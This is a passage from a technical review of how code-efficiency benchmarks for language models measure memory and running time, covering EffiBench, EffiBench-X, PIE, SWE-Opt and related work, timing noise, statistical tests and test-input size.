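Sarıkayak and colleagues subtract the starting level m₀, count anything below it as zero, and divide by the duration:

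time-weighted memory = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, m(t) − m₀) dt

The first is in megabyte-seconds and the second in megabytes. Dividing by T can reverse a ranking. Take one program that holds 100 MB for 10 seconds and another that holds 200 MB for 2 seconds, both above a starting level of zero:

| | 100 MB for 10 s | 200 MB for 2 s | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 100 MB | 200 MB | First |
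| Total memory usage | 1,000 MB·s | 400 MB·s | Second |
| Time-weighted memory | 100 MB | 200 MB | First |

The second program wins on total memory usage only because it is five times as fast. If both formulas use the same starting level, total memory usage is the duration multiplied by the average memory in use, so

reduction in total memory usage = speedup × reduction in average memory

Here the product is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which equals 1,000/400. A benchmark that reports both speedup and total memory usage counts speed twice.

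On EffiBench's 210 shared problems, the seven models' solutions took 3.05 to 3.27 times as long as the human solutions, and their total memory usage was 6.17 to 6.68 times as high. Both measures rank the models in the same order, except that the top two, which are nearly tied, swap places. Peak memory relative to the human solutions was the same for every model, so the differences in total memory usage came mostly from running time.

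The same effect explains the paper's most striking memory result. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's complete table for the counting problem with n and k needed 70.62 times the memory of the human solution, but that figure compares total memory usage. None of the model's correct programs had a peak memory more than 2.05 times that of the human solution, while the slowest took 27.7 times as long. Most of the factor of 70 therefore almost certainly comes from running time.

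Total memory usage is a sensible measure where memory is shared or rented, because a program that finishes early frees its memory for others. Some cloud services bill by the gigabyte-second for this reason. However, total usage does not measure how much memory a program needs.

Time-weighted memory has the opposite weakness, because it can penalise a speedup. A program that spends 8 seconds reading a file with 20 MB in use and then 2 seconds processing it with 200 MB in use averages (8 × 20 + 2 × 200)/10 = 56 MB. An edit that cuts the reading phase to 1 second raises the average to (1 × 20 + 2 × 200)/3 = 140 MB, which is 2.5 times as high. Yet the program is more than three times as fast, has the same peak, and uses no more memory in either phase. Its total memory usage falls from 560 to 420 MB·s.

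Averages also depend more on sampling than peaks do. In a SWE-Opt task on xarray, a Python data library, an edit by Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran about 100 times as fast as the baseline program on the largest inputs. It cut peak memory by a factor of about 16, but time-weighted memory by a factor of more than 460. The edited program may hold its peak only for an instant. It may also have finished after one or two readings, too few for a reliable average, because the sampling interval was set for the much slower baseline.

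### EffiBench-X's memory scores

EffiBench-X, a successor to EffiBench, has 623 competition problems in six languages. Qing and colleagues stop any program that exceeds 10 seconds or 1,024 MiB (about 1.07 GB). A correct program scores

memory peak score = min(1, human peak / program's peak)

and a wrong one scores 0. They score running time and the memory integral, which is EffiBench's total memory usage, in the same way. *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization* (2026) also reports these three measures, with 0 for failures.

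The table gives results for five of the 26 models, averaged over the languages. The last two columns give the averages for correct programs only, calculated by dividing by the pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Time | Memory peak | Memory integral | Time, correct programs | Memory peak, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 75.6% | 45.1% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
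| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 69.4% | 60.1% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 42.6% | 24.0% | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 16.3% | 36.5% | 15.5% | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The memory peak score adds very little to the pass rate. Among correct programs it lies between 0.95 and 0.99 for all 26 models, and ranking the models by it gives exactly the same order as ranking them by pass rate. The memory integral also adds very little to the time score, since the two are within three percentage points of each other for every model.

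Runtime memory probably explains part of this, but not all. C++ programs have little fixed overhead, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct ones still average 0.93 on peak memory. The model's program and the human one may both have to store the same input, which would keep the ratio close to 1. The cap also hides any program that uses less memory than the human one. The integral does add some information in C++, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 43.3 per cent on time but only 26.6 per cent on the integral. Many of its programs must therefore have held more memory on average than the human solutions, even though their peaks were similar.

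### Buying speed with memory

A cache stores results so that the program need not compute them again. Consider a program that answers a million requests, made up of 10,000 different questions that each come up 100 times. Working out an answer takes a millisecond, storing one takes 10 kilobytes, and everything else in the program needs 20 MB. Ignoring the time for looking up stored answers, the cache can have any size:

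| Version | Answers stored | Memory | Time | Speedup | Memory reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 0 | 20 MB | 1,000 s | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5,000 | 70 MB | 505 s | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| C | 9,000 | 110 MB | 109 s | 9.2 | 0.18 |
| D | 10,000 | 120 MB | 10 s | 100 | 0.17 |

Which version is best depends on where it will run, but some comparisons don't depend on that. A fifth version that stores every answer twice would take 10 seconds and need 220 MB, so there would be no reason to prefer it to D. One program beats another if it is at least as fast and uses no more memory, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The programs that no other program beats form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of A, B, C and D.

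Models can make code faster without increasing its memory use, as the memory reductions in ECCO showed. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) found some signs of a trade-off in changes to software repositories. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-Reasoner for faster code, a few of its changes used unusually large amounts of memory. Prompts for maintainable code had a similar effect, so optimising for speed wasn't necessarily the cause.

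### Pairs, limits and weights

The simplest way to handle the trade-off is to report both speedup and memory reduction and let readers weigh them. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* describes a practical use of this approach in a system that sends code to different models for refinement and, for each category of problem, ranks the models separately on time and memory.

Reporting average speedup alongside average memory reduction can still mislead. If one edit has a speedup of 4 and a memory reduction of 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 4, both averages are 2.25, although neither edit improved both. It therefore helps to report the share of tasks on which a model's program beats the baseline in both speed and memory. If a benchmark scores the best of k outputs, both figures have to come from the same output, because figures from different outputs may not describe any single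 program.

PIE's fallback rule raises any value below 1 to 1. Applying it separately to time and memory would give version D a speedup of 100 and a memory reduction of 1, which would hide the sixfold increase in memory. An evaluator should instead choose either the edit or the baseline and take both figures from that program.

One way to handle the trade-off is to set a memory limit and choose the fastest correct program that fits within it. With a limit of 100 MB the winner is B, and with 128 MB it is D. This suits a phone or a rented server, where exceeding the limit stops the program and staying far below it may bring no benefit. But the result depends on the limit, and one high enough for every program to fit has no effect on the ranking. Reporting the winner at several limits, or plotting the best speedup at each one, would avoid relying on a single arbitrary choice.

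Weighting combines the two figures into one score, for example

score = speedup × (memory reduction)ʷ

where w sets how much memory matters. At w = 1, D scores 16.7 and A scores 1. D leads for any w below about 2.57, and A leads above that. B and C never lead, whatever the weight, although B is the best choice for anyone with 100 MB. A weighted score can therefore overlook programs that a memory limit would select. EffiBench's total memory usage is also a weighted score, though Huang and colleagues do not present it as one: it multiplies time by average memory and so gives them equal weight.

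The weight given to memory relative to speed is easiest to defend when it comes from real prices for processor time and memory. Without prices, publishing each pair of speed and memory measurements lets readers apply their own weight or limit, which they can't do with only a combined score.

### BEST

*BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds trade-offs between time and memory into its tasks. Each of its 440 programming tasks is split into subtasks that vary in difficulty and resource limits. For each subtask, experts supplied strong reference solutions that balance time and memory differently.

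If D were the only reference solution, version A would look 100 times too slow, and if A were the only one, D would appear to use six times too much memory. With both as references, an evaluator can recognise each as a good solution for its own purpose. Memory limits that vary by subtask also test whether a model can write B when only 100 MB is available.

Shen and colleagues introduce a score called dual@k, which, according to their summary, measures generated code's efficiency in both speed and memory use. The name follows pass@k, so k is presumably the number of outputs allowed per task. They tested 50 models and found that current models often struggle to write efficient code, especially at reducing memory use.

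That finding seems to contradict EffiBench-X, where correct programs came within a few per cent of the human solutions on peak memory. The tasks probably explain the difference. An ordinary program can match a human solution whose author had no particular reason to save memory. Meeting a tight limit or matching a reference written to use little memory requires deliberately saving memory, which seems much harder for models. The SWE-Opt results are consistent with this, since its experts measurably reduced peak memory on 70.6 per cent of the tasks and no model did so on more than 2 per cent.

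## How does timing noise affect the result?

Peak memory typically differs by 1 per cent or less between runs of the same program, but running time varies much more. Shypula and colleagues measured this variation in a control experiment for PIE. They used Hyperfine, a tool made for precise benchmarking, to time 500 pairs of programs in which the "slow" and "fast" versions were identical. Every speedup should have been 1, but the average was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5 per cent of pairs had a speedup of 1.91.

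Part of the apparent gain comes from using the arithmetic mean, because a doubling raises it more than a halving lowers it. If a program takes 1 second half of the time and 2 seconds the other half, dividing one random timing by another gives an average of 1.125. This averaging effect probably doesn't account for all of PIE's 12 per cent. If the logarithms of the running times follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.36 corresponds to an average of about 1.06, so something else seems to have favoured the second program in each pair, perhaps the order in which the two ran.

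### Why identical code takes different times

A computer rarely runs one program at a time. The operating system switches the processor between programs and interrupts them to deal with the network or the disk, and a program's measured time can include these pauses. Interruptions also disturb the caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Reading from a cache can be a hundred times as fast as reading from main memory, so a program slows down if another one has just replaced its data. On a rented server, other customers' programs may compete for the same caches. Room temperature can also change the measured time, because it affects the processor's clock speed.

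The start of a run is also untypical, because the first call of a function may have to load libraries and fill caches that later calls reuse. This warm-up takes longer in Java, where a virtual machine runs the program and translates frequently used parts into faster machine code as it goes. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout explain in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (2007) that some virtual machines find these parts by checking at timed intervals which code is running. A small difference in timing can therefore change which parts get translated, and so how fast the rest of the run is.

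Waiting for the speed to settle doesn't always work. According to a 2018 talk at the programming conference ECOOP, few modern virtual machines reached a steady peak on well-known benchmarks, and some slowed down over time.

### Bias that repetition does not remove

Repeated runs average out random interruptions, but they can't correct for something that stays the same in every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009) using environment variables, the text settings that an operating system passes to every program it starts. They timed a short loop that added to three counters, and changed only the length of an environment variable that the program never used. The running time often changed by about 33 per cent, and once by almost 300 per cent.

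The operating system places these settings in memory ahead of the program's local variables, so a longer setting moves every local variable to a different address. The processor handles some arrangements of addresses more slowly than others.

Mytkowicz and colleagues then tested whether a compiler's more aggressive optimisation setting, O3, produces faster programs than the standard O2. For a benchmark program called perlbench, the measured speedup ranged from 0.91 to 1.07 depending on the length of the unused variable. Link order, the order in which the compiler's tools join the parts of a program together, had a similar effect. O3 appeared 7 per cent slower with some orders and 8 per cent faster with others.

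Each of these results came from five runs per setting and had a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval. (Such intervals should contain the true mean in 95 per cent of experiments.) A researcher with only one set-up could have reached either conclusion, and it would have looked precise. Using more benchmark programs did not solve the problem, since the average speedup over 12 programs still varied by 7 per cent across 66 set-ups.

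Mytkowicz and colleagues propose deliberately varying the set-up, which turns a hidden bias into visible random variation. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 combinations. This gave a speedup of 1.007 ± 0.003.

Layout seems to matter less in longer runs. Mytkowicz and colleagues used reduced inputs to save time. Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, confirmed the effect of link order on small inputs but found little variation on full-size ones, at most 1.7 per cent with randomised layouts. But randomising made two of the 12 programs consistently slower, by 3.3 and 6.8 per cent. Such effects can't explain a doubling of speed, but they could produce or hide a gain of a few per cent. Since any edit to a compiled program may shift the code around it, a small measured speedup could come from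 the new layout rather than the new method.

### Which part of the experiment to repeat

An evaluator can repeat a measurement by calling a function again, restarting the program, or recompiling it. Kalibera and Jones show that the choice matters, because variation can arise at any of these levels. For lusearch, a Java text-search benchmark, measurements within one run differed by about 3 per cent, while the averages of separate runs differed by about 30 per cent. The average of a hundred measurements within one run would have a standard error of only 0.3 per cent, but the next run's average could easily differ from it by 30 per cent.

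More measurements per run are cheap, though, and sometimes they are enough. To get the most precision from a given amount of computing time, Kalibera and Jones calculate the number of measurements per run as

r = √(c₂/c₁) × (t₁/t₂), rounded up

Here c₁ is the time for one more measurement in the same run, c₂ is the time to start and warm up a new run, t₁ is the variation within runs, and t₂ is the variation that each new run adds.

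| Program | c₁ | c₂ | t₁ | t₂ | Measurements per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lusearch | 1.7 s | 12.3 s | 3.4% | 30.3% | 1 |
| bloat | 35.5 s | 110.0 s | 14.0% | 2.7% | 10 |
| xalan | 6.7 s | 71.8 s | 3.5% | 0.8% | 15 |

For the Java program lusearch, every measurement should come from a new run, and it takes about 139 runs to estimate the mean to within 5 per cent. Many of the other Java programs need only five to ten runs for that precision or better, so using the same number of runs for every program in a benchmark wastes time on some and leaves the results for others too uncertain.

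Kalibera and Jones also tested two automatic rules for deciding when warm-up is over. One discarded up to 247 measurements of lusearch on a machine where five would have been enough. In other cases the rules stopped too early. Kalibera and Jones recommend looking at a plot of the running times once for each program and machine. If the times never settle, the evaluator should take the same measurement, say the tenth, from every run, because switching between measurements can change the result by tens of per cent.

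### How best of k turns noise into speedup

Comparing programs by their fastest runs alone can mislead. Some evaluators do this because they reason that interruptions can only add time. Georges and colleagues show the problem with a Java program that they ran 30 times with each of five garbage collectors. By fastest run, SemiSpace clearly beat GenCopy, but SemiSpace had at least one very good run and many mediocre ones, and the two averages were very close. By the same measure, GenCopy looked no better than a third collector that was significantly slower on average.

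Best of k has the same weakness. Suppose a model returns the original program k times, and an evaluator times each copy against the original and keeps the highest speedup. If the measured speedups are independent and follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of PIE's control experiment, the expected best is

1.12 + 0.36 × e(k)

where e(k) is the expected largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For k = 8, e(k) is about 1.42, so the expected best is 1.63.

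| Copies timed | Expected best speedup of an unchanged program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.63 |
| 40 | 1.90 |

A model that returned every program unchanged would therefore score higher than the 1.60 that GPT-3.5 achieved in PIE with eight attempts and step-by-step reasoning. Noise would also inflate the number of successes. Under the same assumptions, 52 per cent of unchanged programs would appear at least 10 per cent faster with one attempt, and with eight attempts, 99.7 per cent of tasks would have at least one such result.

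PIE's published scores don't contain this error, because they come from a simulator. The calculation depends on its assumptions. If the evaluator timed the original once and used that timing for all eight copies, the eight speedups would share part of their error, and the expected best would be about 1.48. On quiet hardware with a standard deviation of 0.02 and no systematic bias, the best of eight would be only 1.03.

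An evaluator can remove this inflation with little extra work by timing the winner again and reporting only the new measurement. For the unchanged programs, this would bring the average back from 1.63 to 1.12. The evaluator may still pick the wrong winner from the first round, but lucky timings in that round no longer inflate the score.

PIE's fallback rule also inflates the average speedup, though by less, even with one attempt. It counts every speedup below 1 as 1, so it discards noise that makes an unchanged program look slower but keeps noise that makes it look faster. Applied to the noisy timings of unchanged programs, the rule would raise their average speedup from 1.12 to 1.21.

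### Simulating a processor

Shypula and colleagues avoid timing noise by running every program in gem5, software that simulates a processor in detail and calculates how long the program would take on it. A program without random behaviour gets the same time in every simulation, so other researchers can reproduce the scores exactly. They can also simulate processors they don't own.

Simulating a processor takes far longer than running code on a real one, and the dataset required 42.8 million simulations. Shypula and colleagues stopped each simulation after two minutes and left out tests that caused many timeouts, which limits how large the inputs can be. They acknowledge that the time limit may bring back a little variability, presumably because a simulation close to the limit can finish on one computer but not on another.

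The simulated times are for one processor design, Intel's Skylake, and an edit that suits its caches may help less on a phone. A simulator can also reproduce the same layout bias in every run. When Mytkowicz and colleagues used m5, a forerunner of gem5, changing only the link order moved one program's measured speedup between 0.8 and 1.1. They traced the difference to whether a frequently repeated loop fitted into a single cache line. A benchmark that uses simulation therefore still needs to vary the set-up, even though it doesn't need repeated runs.

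### Counting instructions

Peng and colleagues got stable figures for COFFE with fewer resources by using instruction counts, which Linux can report for any program. To compare these counts with running times, they ran each reference program 12 times and dropped the highest and lowest values. Running times had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 5.7 per cent of the mean, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 per cent for instruction counts.

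If running times have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, each program needs about 50 runs before a 2 per cent difference between them is twice its standard error. Instruction counts vary much less, so one run of each program is usually enough.

Peng and colleagues justify the substitution with a textbook equation:

processor time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

They argue that cycles per instruction and time per cycle depend on the machine, so only the number of instructions depends on the program. This is true of time per cycle, but cycles per instruction also depend on the program, because they rise whenever the processor has to wait for data. A program can add up a large table row by row or column by column with nearly the same instructions, but one order may use the cache well and the other badly. If both versions execute a billion instructions on a processor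 with 3 billion cycles per second, instruction counts would rate them as equal, but the version that uses the cache well might average half a cycle per instruction and take 0.17 seconds, while the other averages three cycles and takes 1 second.

Instruction counts also don't reflect the time saved by parallelism. Dividing a calculation among 16 processor cores can greatly reduce the running time, but the total number of instructions stays the same or rises slightly. The large gains that models achieved with 16 threads in *HPC-Bench* would not show up in instruction counts.

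Peng and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction counts and running times. This is reassuring for COFFE's small, single-threaded Python programs, where most gains come from doing less work. However, a correlation across many different programs can be high because some do far more work than others. It doesn't show that instruction counts would correctly rank two solutions to the same problem, which a benchmark has to do.

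### Repeated runs and a statistical test

Evaluators who want real running times, including the effects of caches and parallelism, have to repeat their measurements. EffiBench and Mercury time each program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the programs from all four benchmarks 30 times each and compared the results with the Mann-Whitney test.

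The test uses only the order of the running times, so one extremely slow run has little influence. Suppose the old program takes 10.0, 10.4, 10.6 and 11.0 seconds in four runs, and the new one takes 9.6, 9.8, 10.2 and 10.5. Comparing every old run with every new one gives 16 pairs, and the new program is faster in 13 of them. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the two programs had the same distribution of running times. In that case, all 70 ways of dividing the eight times into two groups of four would be equally likely, and 14 of them are at least this lopsided. The p-value is therefore 14/70, or 0.20. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so four runs of each program are too few to establish a difference here.

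Cliff's delta uses the same pairs to describe how consistently one program beats the other:

delta = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

In the example, the new program wins 13 of the 16 pairs and loses 3, so Cliff's delta is (13 − 3)/16 = 0.63. It would be 0 if each program won half of the pairs, and 1 if the new program won them all. Le and colleagues treat values below 0.147 as negligible, values from 0.147 to 0.33 as small, values up to 0.474 as medium, and anything higher as large.

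A task from Mercury illustrates the use of both the p-value and the effect size. Its supposedly faster solution only reorders the original's conditions. After 30 runs of each program, the p-value was 0.18 and the effect size was 0.1, which means that the "faster" solution was faster in about 55 per cent of the comparisons between runs. Mercury's single timing had evidently recorded noise as an improvement.

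Neither delta nor the p-value measures the size of the gain. A program that is 0.1 per cent faster in every run has a delta of 1. The p-value also depends on the number of runs. If running times vary by 2 per cent, a test with 30 runs of each program will usually miss a difference of 0.5 per cent, while a test with 1,000 runs will almost certainly detect it. Kalibera and Jones therefore advise against relying on significance tests and recommend a confidence interval for the speedup.

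If the mean running times of the two programs are accurate to within e₁ and e₂ per cent, and both errors are small, the speedup is accurate to within about √(e₁² + e₂²) per cent. With 3 per cent for each program, that is 4.2 per cent, so a measured speedup of 2 has an interval from about 1.92 to 2.08. Kalibera and Jones found that only 3 of 65 recent papers with such ratios had tried to give an interval.

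These tests and intervals assume that the runs are independent. Treating thirty calls within one run of a program like lusearch as independent runs would make the result look far more certain than it is. Best-of-k scoring also makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator tests eight unchanged programs for an improvement at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one passes is 34 per cent.

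### How SWE-Opt measures running time

Sarıkayak and colleagues combine several of these precautions in SWE-Opt, and adjust the number of repetitions to each workload.

| Step | Settings |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 3 untimed calls, then 3 to 10 timed calls, aiming for a total of 1 second |
| Calls per measurement | Enough to fill about 0.36 seconds, but at least 5 and at most 1,000 |
| Warm-up | 5 to 12 calls, ending early once the last 4 vary by less than 8% |
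| Sampling | 5 to 12 measurements, ending early once the 90% confidence interval is at most 10% of the mean wide, or after 30 seconds |
| Noise threshold | The change must be at least twice the widest confidence interval |

The framework calibrates each workload once, on the baseline program. If a typical call takes 20 milliseconds, each measurement is the median time of 0.36/0.02 = 18 calls. The edited program uses the same number of calls. The framework restores the input data before every call, so changes made by an earlier call can't speed up a later one.

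Sarıkayak and colleagues then run warm-up calls until the last four times are similar, as measured by their standard deviation divided by their mean, or until they reach 12 calls. The similarity condition is fairly loose. A function still getting 2 per cent faster with every call would pass, because its last four times would vary by less than 3 per cent. Automatic rules worked poorly for Java, so this is a weak point, though probably a less serious one for Python, whose standard interpreter does much less compiling during a run.

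Sampling then continues until the mean is precise enough. After each measurement from the fifth onwards, the framework computes the relative width of the 90 per cent confidence interval:

relative width = 2 × 1.645 × standard deviation / (√n × mean)

Here n is the number of measurements. If the measurements vary by 5 per cent, the relative width after five of them is 7.4 per cent, and sampling can stop. If they vary by 10 per cent, sampling has to continue until the eleventh. Peak memory and time-weighted memory have to meet the same condition. The factor 1.645 is correct for large samples, but for five measurements it should be 2.13. The intervals for workloads that stop after five measurements are therefore about 30 per cent wider than the formula gives.

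The whole procedure takes place in several fresh containers, which are isolated environments with their own copies of the project and its libraries. Each container starts a new process with a new arrangement of memory, so this step captures the variation between runs that Kalibera and Jones found important. It doesn't capture variation from compilation, because every container starts from the same prebuilt image. Sarıkayak and colleagues do not report how many containers they used.

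They then discard single measurements and whole containers that lie too far from the median. This removes the effects of unrelated programs running at the same time, but it could also remove genuine variation, since some programs are much slower in some runs than in others.

For the final filter, Sarıkayak and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio for each workload:

signal-to-noise ratio = percentage change / widest relative interval

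A workload counts only if its running time changes by at least twice the widest of four intervals, one within containers and one between containers for each of the baseline and edited programs. If the running time falls by 12 per cent, the workload counts when the widest interval is 5 per cent (a ratio of 2.4) but not when it is 8 per cent (a ratio of 1.5). When the widest interval is 10 per cent, the running time must change by at least 20 per cent, which for an improvement means a speedup of at least 1.25.

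A threshold of 2 is stricter than a conventional test. The width of a 90 per cent interval is about 3.3 standard errors, so the change has to be at least 6.6 standard errors of the noisier mean. For modest changes, that is more than 4.6 standard errors of the difference between the two programs, whereas a conventional test requires about 2. False improvements should be very rare, but many real ones will not qualify.

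The experiments ran on a MacBook Pro. Sarıkayak and colleagues tied each container to one processor core, gave it 30 gigabytes of memory and limited the numerical libraries to a single thread. These limits make the timings steadier but hide any gain from parallel work in those libraries. On a Mac, containers run inside a virtual machine, so the fixed core is a virtual one, and the laptop may still move the work between fast and slow physical cores. Fresh containers and the strict threshold partly protect the results against this.

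### Averaging only the effects that clear the threshold

The filter makes each reported improvement more credible but distorts the average. Sarıkayak and colleagues calculate the mean speedup using only tasks with a detectable improvement or slowdown. This excludes small effects, so the remaining effects are larger than the typical effect.

Timing noise adds to this distortion. Suppose 100 edits each save 10 per cent of the running time, the measurements have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and only measured savings of at least 15 per cent count. About 16 edits will clear the threshold, all because of favourable errors, and their measured savings will average 17.6 per cent. A reader would conclude that a few edits worked well, when all 100 saved the same 10 per cent. SWE-Opt's threshold is much higher relative to the noise, so noise inflates its figures less, and the omission of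 small effects probably matters more than noise there.

The filter can also reverse a comparison. Sarıkayak and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two conditions. When it received exactly the files that the expert had changed, its changes had a detectable effect on running time in 2.0 per cent of tasks, with a mean speedup of 6.67 in those tasks. When a keyword search chose the files, the figures were 12.7 per cent and 2.28. The first condition's mean is almost three times as high, but if every other task counts as a speedup of 1.0, the means are 1.11 and 1.16, and the keyword search is slightly ahead.

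Sarıkayak and colleagues publish the share of tasks that clear the filter, which makes this recalculation possible, and they advise reading that share together with the mean. But 1.0 is a guess at the speedup from a correct edit whose effect was too small to detect. The real speedup might be 1.1 or 0.95.

A better remedy is to report the measured speedup and a confidence interval for every task, whether or not the effect is detectable. Wrong outputs can still receive a fallback score. For correct ones, the average should use the measured value, even if it is 0.98 or 1.03, because random errors in both directions largely cancel over many tasks. With 100 tasks and an independent error of 5 per cent in each, timing noise gives the average a standard error of only 0.5 per cent, though the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. A geometric mean is safer than an arithmetic mean, which tends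 to come out above 1 for noisy ratios even when nothing has changed.

Intervals also distinguish an edit that had little effect from one whose effect is uncertain, whereas a filter treats both alike. If an edit has a measured speedup of 1.02 and an interval from 0.99 to 1.05, it almost certainly made little difference. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7, the edit might have made the program much slower or much faster, and the evaluator needs more runs to find out.

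## Do the test inputs reveal differences in speed?

Careful timing can't help if the test inputs are so small that a fast program and a slow one do almost the same amount of work. One task in ENAMEL asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The baseline program tries every group of three. The reference solution goes through the pairs and stores the number that would complete each one, so it can detect an answer with a single lookup. According to Le and colleagues, the longest list in the tests has six numbers.

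| Numbers in the list | Groups of three | Pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4,950 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,500 | 333 |

The table gives the most steps each program can need. If every step took a tenth of a microsecond, the baseline program would finish six numbers in 2 microseconds and a thousand in about 17 seconds. In practice, a pair takes longer to process than a group of three, because the reference solution has to search its stored numbers and add to them, so it could even be slower than the baseline on six numbers. More tests of the same size wouldn't help, because a hundred lists of six numbers need up to 2,000 groups or 1,500 pairs, the same ratio as for one list.

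Both programs stop as soon as they find three numbers that add up to zero, so even a long list may take little work. *Results of Code LLama 34B on HumanEval/40* (2023) reprints HumanEval's tests for this task, and the six-number list there is 2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7. Since 2 − 5 + 3 = 0, the baseline program stops after checking five groups and the reference solution after three pairs. A thousand small random numbers, some of them negative, would probably end the search almost as early. A thousand positive numbers would make both programs search to the end, because no three of them can add up to zero.

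### Re-running four benchmarks

Le and colleagues measured how common this problem is in 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury, each with a baseline program and a supposedly faster solution. They ran each program 30 times on an otherwise idle desktop computer. The table shows how many of the solutions were significantly faster by the Mann-Whitney test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Significantly faster | Share |
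|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| Total | 1,538 | 94 | 6.1% |

If the 30 runs of each program were independent, nearly all of the 94 improvements are real. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would make about 77 of 1,538 equally fast pairs look like improvements, but 92 of the 94 have a large Cliff's delta (at least 0.474). A delta of about 0.25 is enough for significance with 30 runs. Equally fast programs would reach 0.474 less than once in a thousand comparisons, or about once in the whole study.

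The same calculation casts doubt on the other 1,444 tasks. If most of them were pairs of equally fast programs, chance should have produced dozens of small and medium effects, but the study found only two. In many of these tasks, the "faster" solution was probably slower than the baseline or the comparison failed. Le and colleagues count a task as not significant if the faster solution fails a test that the baseline passes, or if any run exceeds 300 seconds. They don't say how many tasks this affected. Under this rule, a task counts as showing no improvement even if the baseline times out and the reference solution finishes at once.

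EffiBench's "faster" solutions are especially likely to be slower than their baselines. Le and colleagues write that these solutions are programs by GPT-3.5. The baselines are EffiBench's human answers. The commercial models that Huang and colleagues compared took about three times as long as the human answers, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. But leaving EffiBench out barely changes the result, since 38 of 538 solutions (7.1 per cent) in the other three benchmarks were significantly faster.

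The ENAMEL figure is doubtful for a different reason. Le and colleagues may well have run HumanEval's tests instead of ENAMEL's, which have much larger inputs and which users of the *ENAMEL* library download as a separate file. The re-evaluation has 164 tasks, the same number as HumanEval, but ENAMEL has only 142 because Qiu and colleagues removed those whose running time doesn't grow with the input. The six-number list also matches HumanEval's test. On ENAMEL's larger inputs, 34 HumanEval solutions exceed the time limit (twice the reference solution's longest time), and these alone are three times as many clear differences as Le and colleagues found.

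Something similar may have happened with EvalPerf. One of its tasks is to count how often each item occurs in a nested list, and Le and colleagues describe that task's test inputs as small. Yet EvalPerf's designers increased the size of its inputs until a program ran out of time or memory. The 6.1 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that ordinary correctness tests hide differences in speed, but weaker evidence about the inputs that ENAMEL and EvalPerf supply for measuring performance.

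### Improvements that the tests missed

Two solutions may differ in speed even when the measured difference isn't statistically significant. Two of the researchers read the code for a sample of 308 of the 1,444 supposedly faster solutions to find out what had been changed.

| Change from the baseline program | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None, the programs are identical | 15 |
| Reorganised code, such as renamed variables | 80 |
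| A built-in function in place of equivalent code | 4 |
| A different method | 183 |
| A different data structure | 26 |

They judged that the first three kinds of change, covering 99 tasks, could not affect speed. This is questionable for the built-in functions, though these account for only four of the tasks. In Python, a built-in such as sum usually runs faster than a hand-written loop because it executes compiled code, and the expert who wrote ENAMEL's reference solutions used built-ins for this reason.

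The other 209 changes should make a program faster on suitable inputs. In the nested-list task, for example, the baseline searches the whole list again for every item, while the faster solution counts everything in one pass. Two language models classified the remaining 1,136 tasks and found potential improvements in 74 to 76 per cent of them. Their labels had agreed fairly well with the researchers' on the first 308 tasks.

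Reading code can show that a program should be faster, but confirming it requires a demanding input. Le and colleagues therefore had language models write new tests for 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 without a meaningful change. One model call wrote the tests, and the framework ran them on the baseline program. If a test failed, a second call diagnosed the error and a third repaired the test. Each task received up to ten tests, and the framework discarded any that still failed after several rounds.

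The table shows how many of the 1,345 reference solutions were significantly faster on the new tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
| Mercury | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |
| Total | 1,345 | 323 (24%) | 342 (25%) |

One EffiBench task is to find the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character. The original tests used strings of at most ten characters, and the new ones used strings of a million. The baseline and the faster program both take time proportional to the length of the string, but the faster one jumps ahead where the baseline advances one character at a time. Long inputs can reveal a difference in speed even when running times grow at the same rate, because the fixed time spent starting and calling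 the program becomes a small share of the total.

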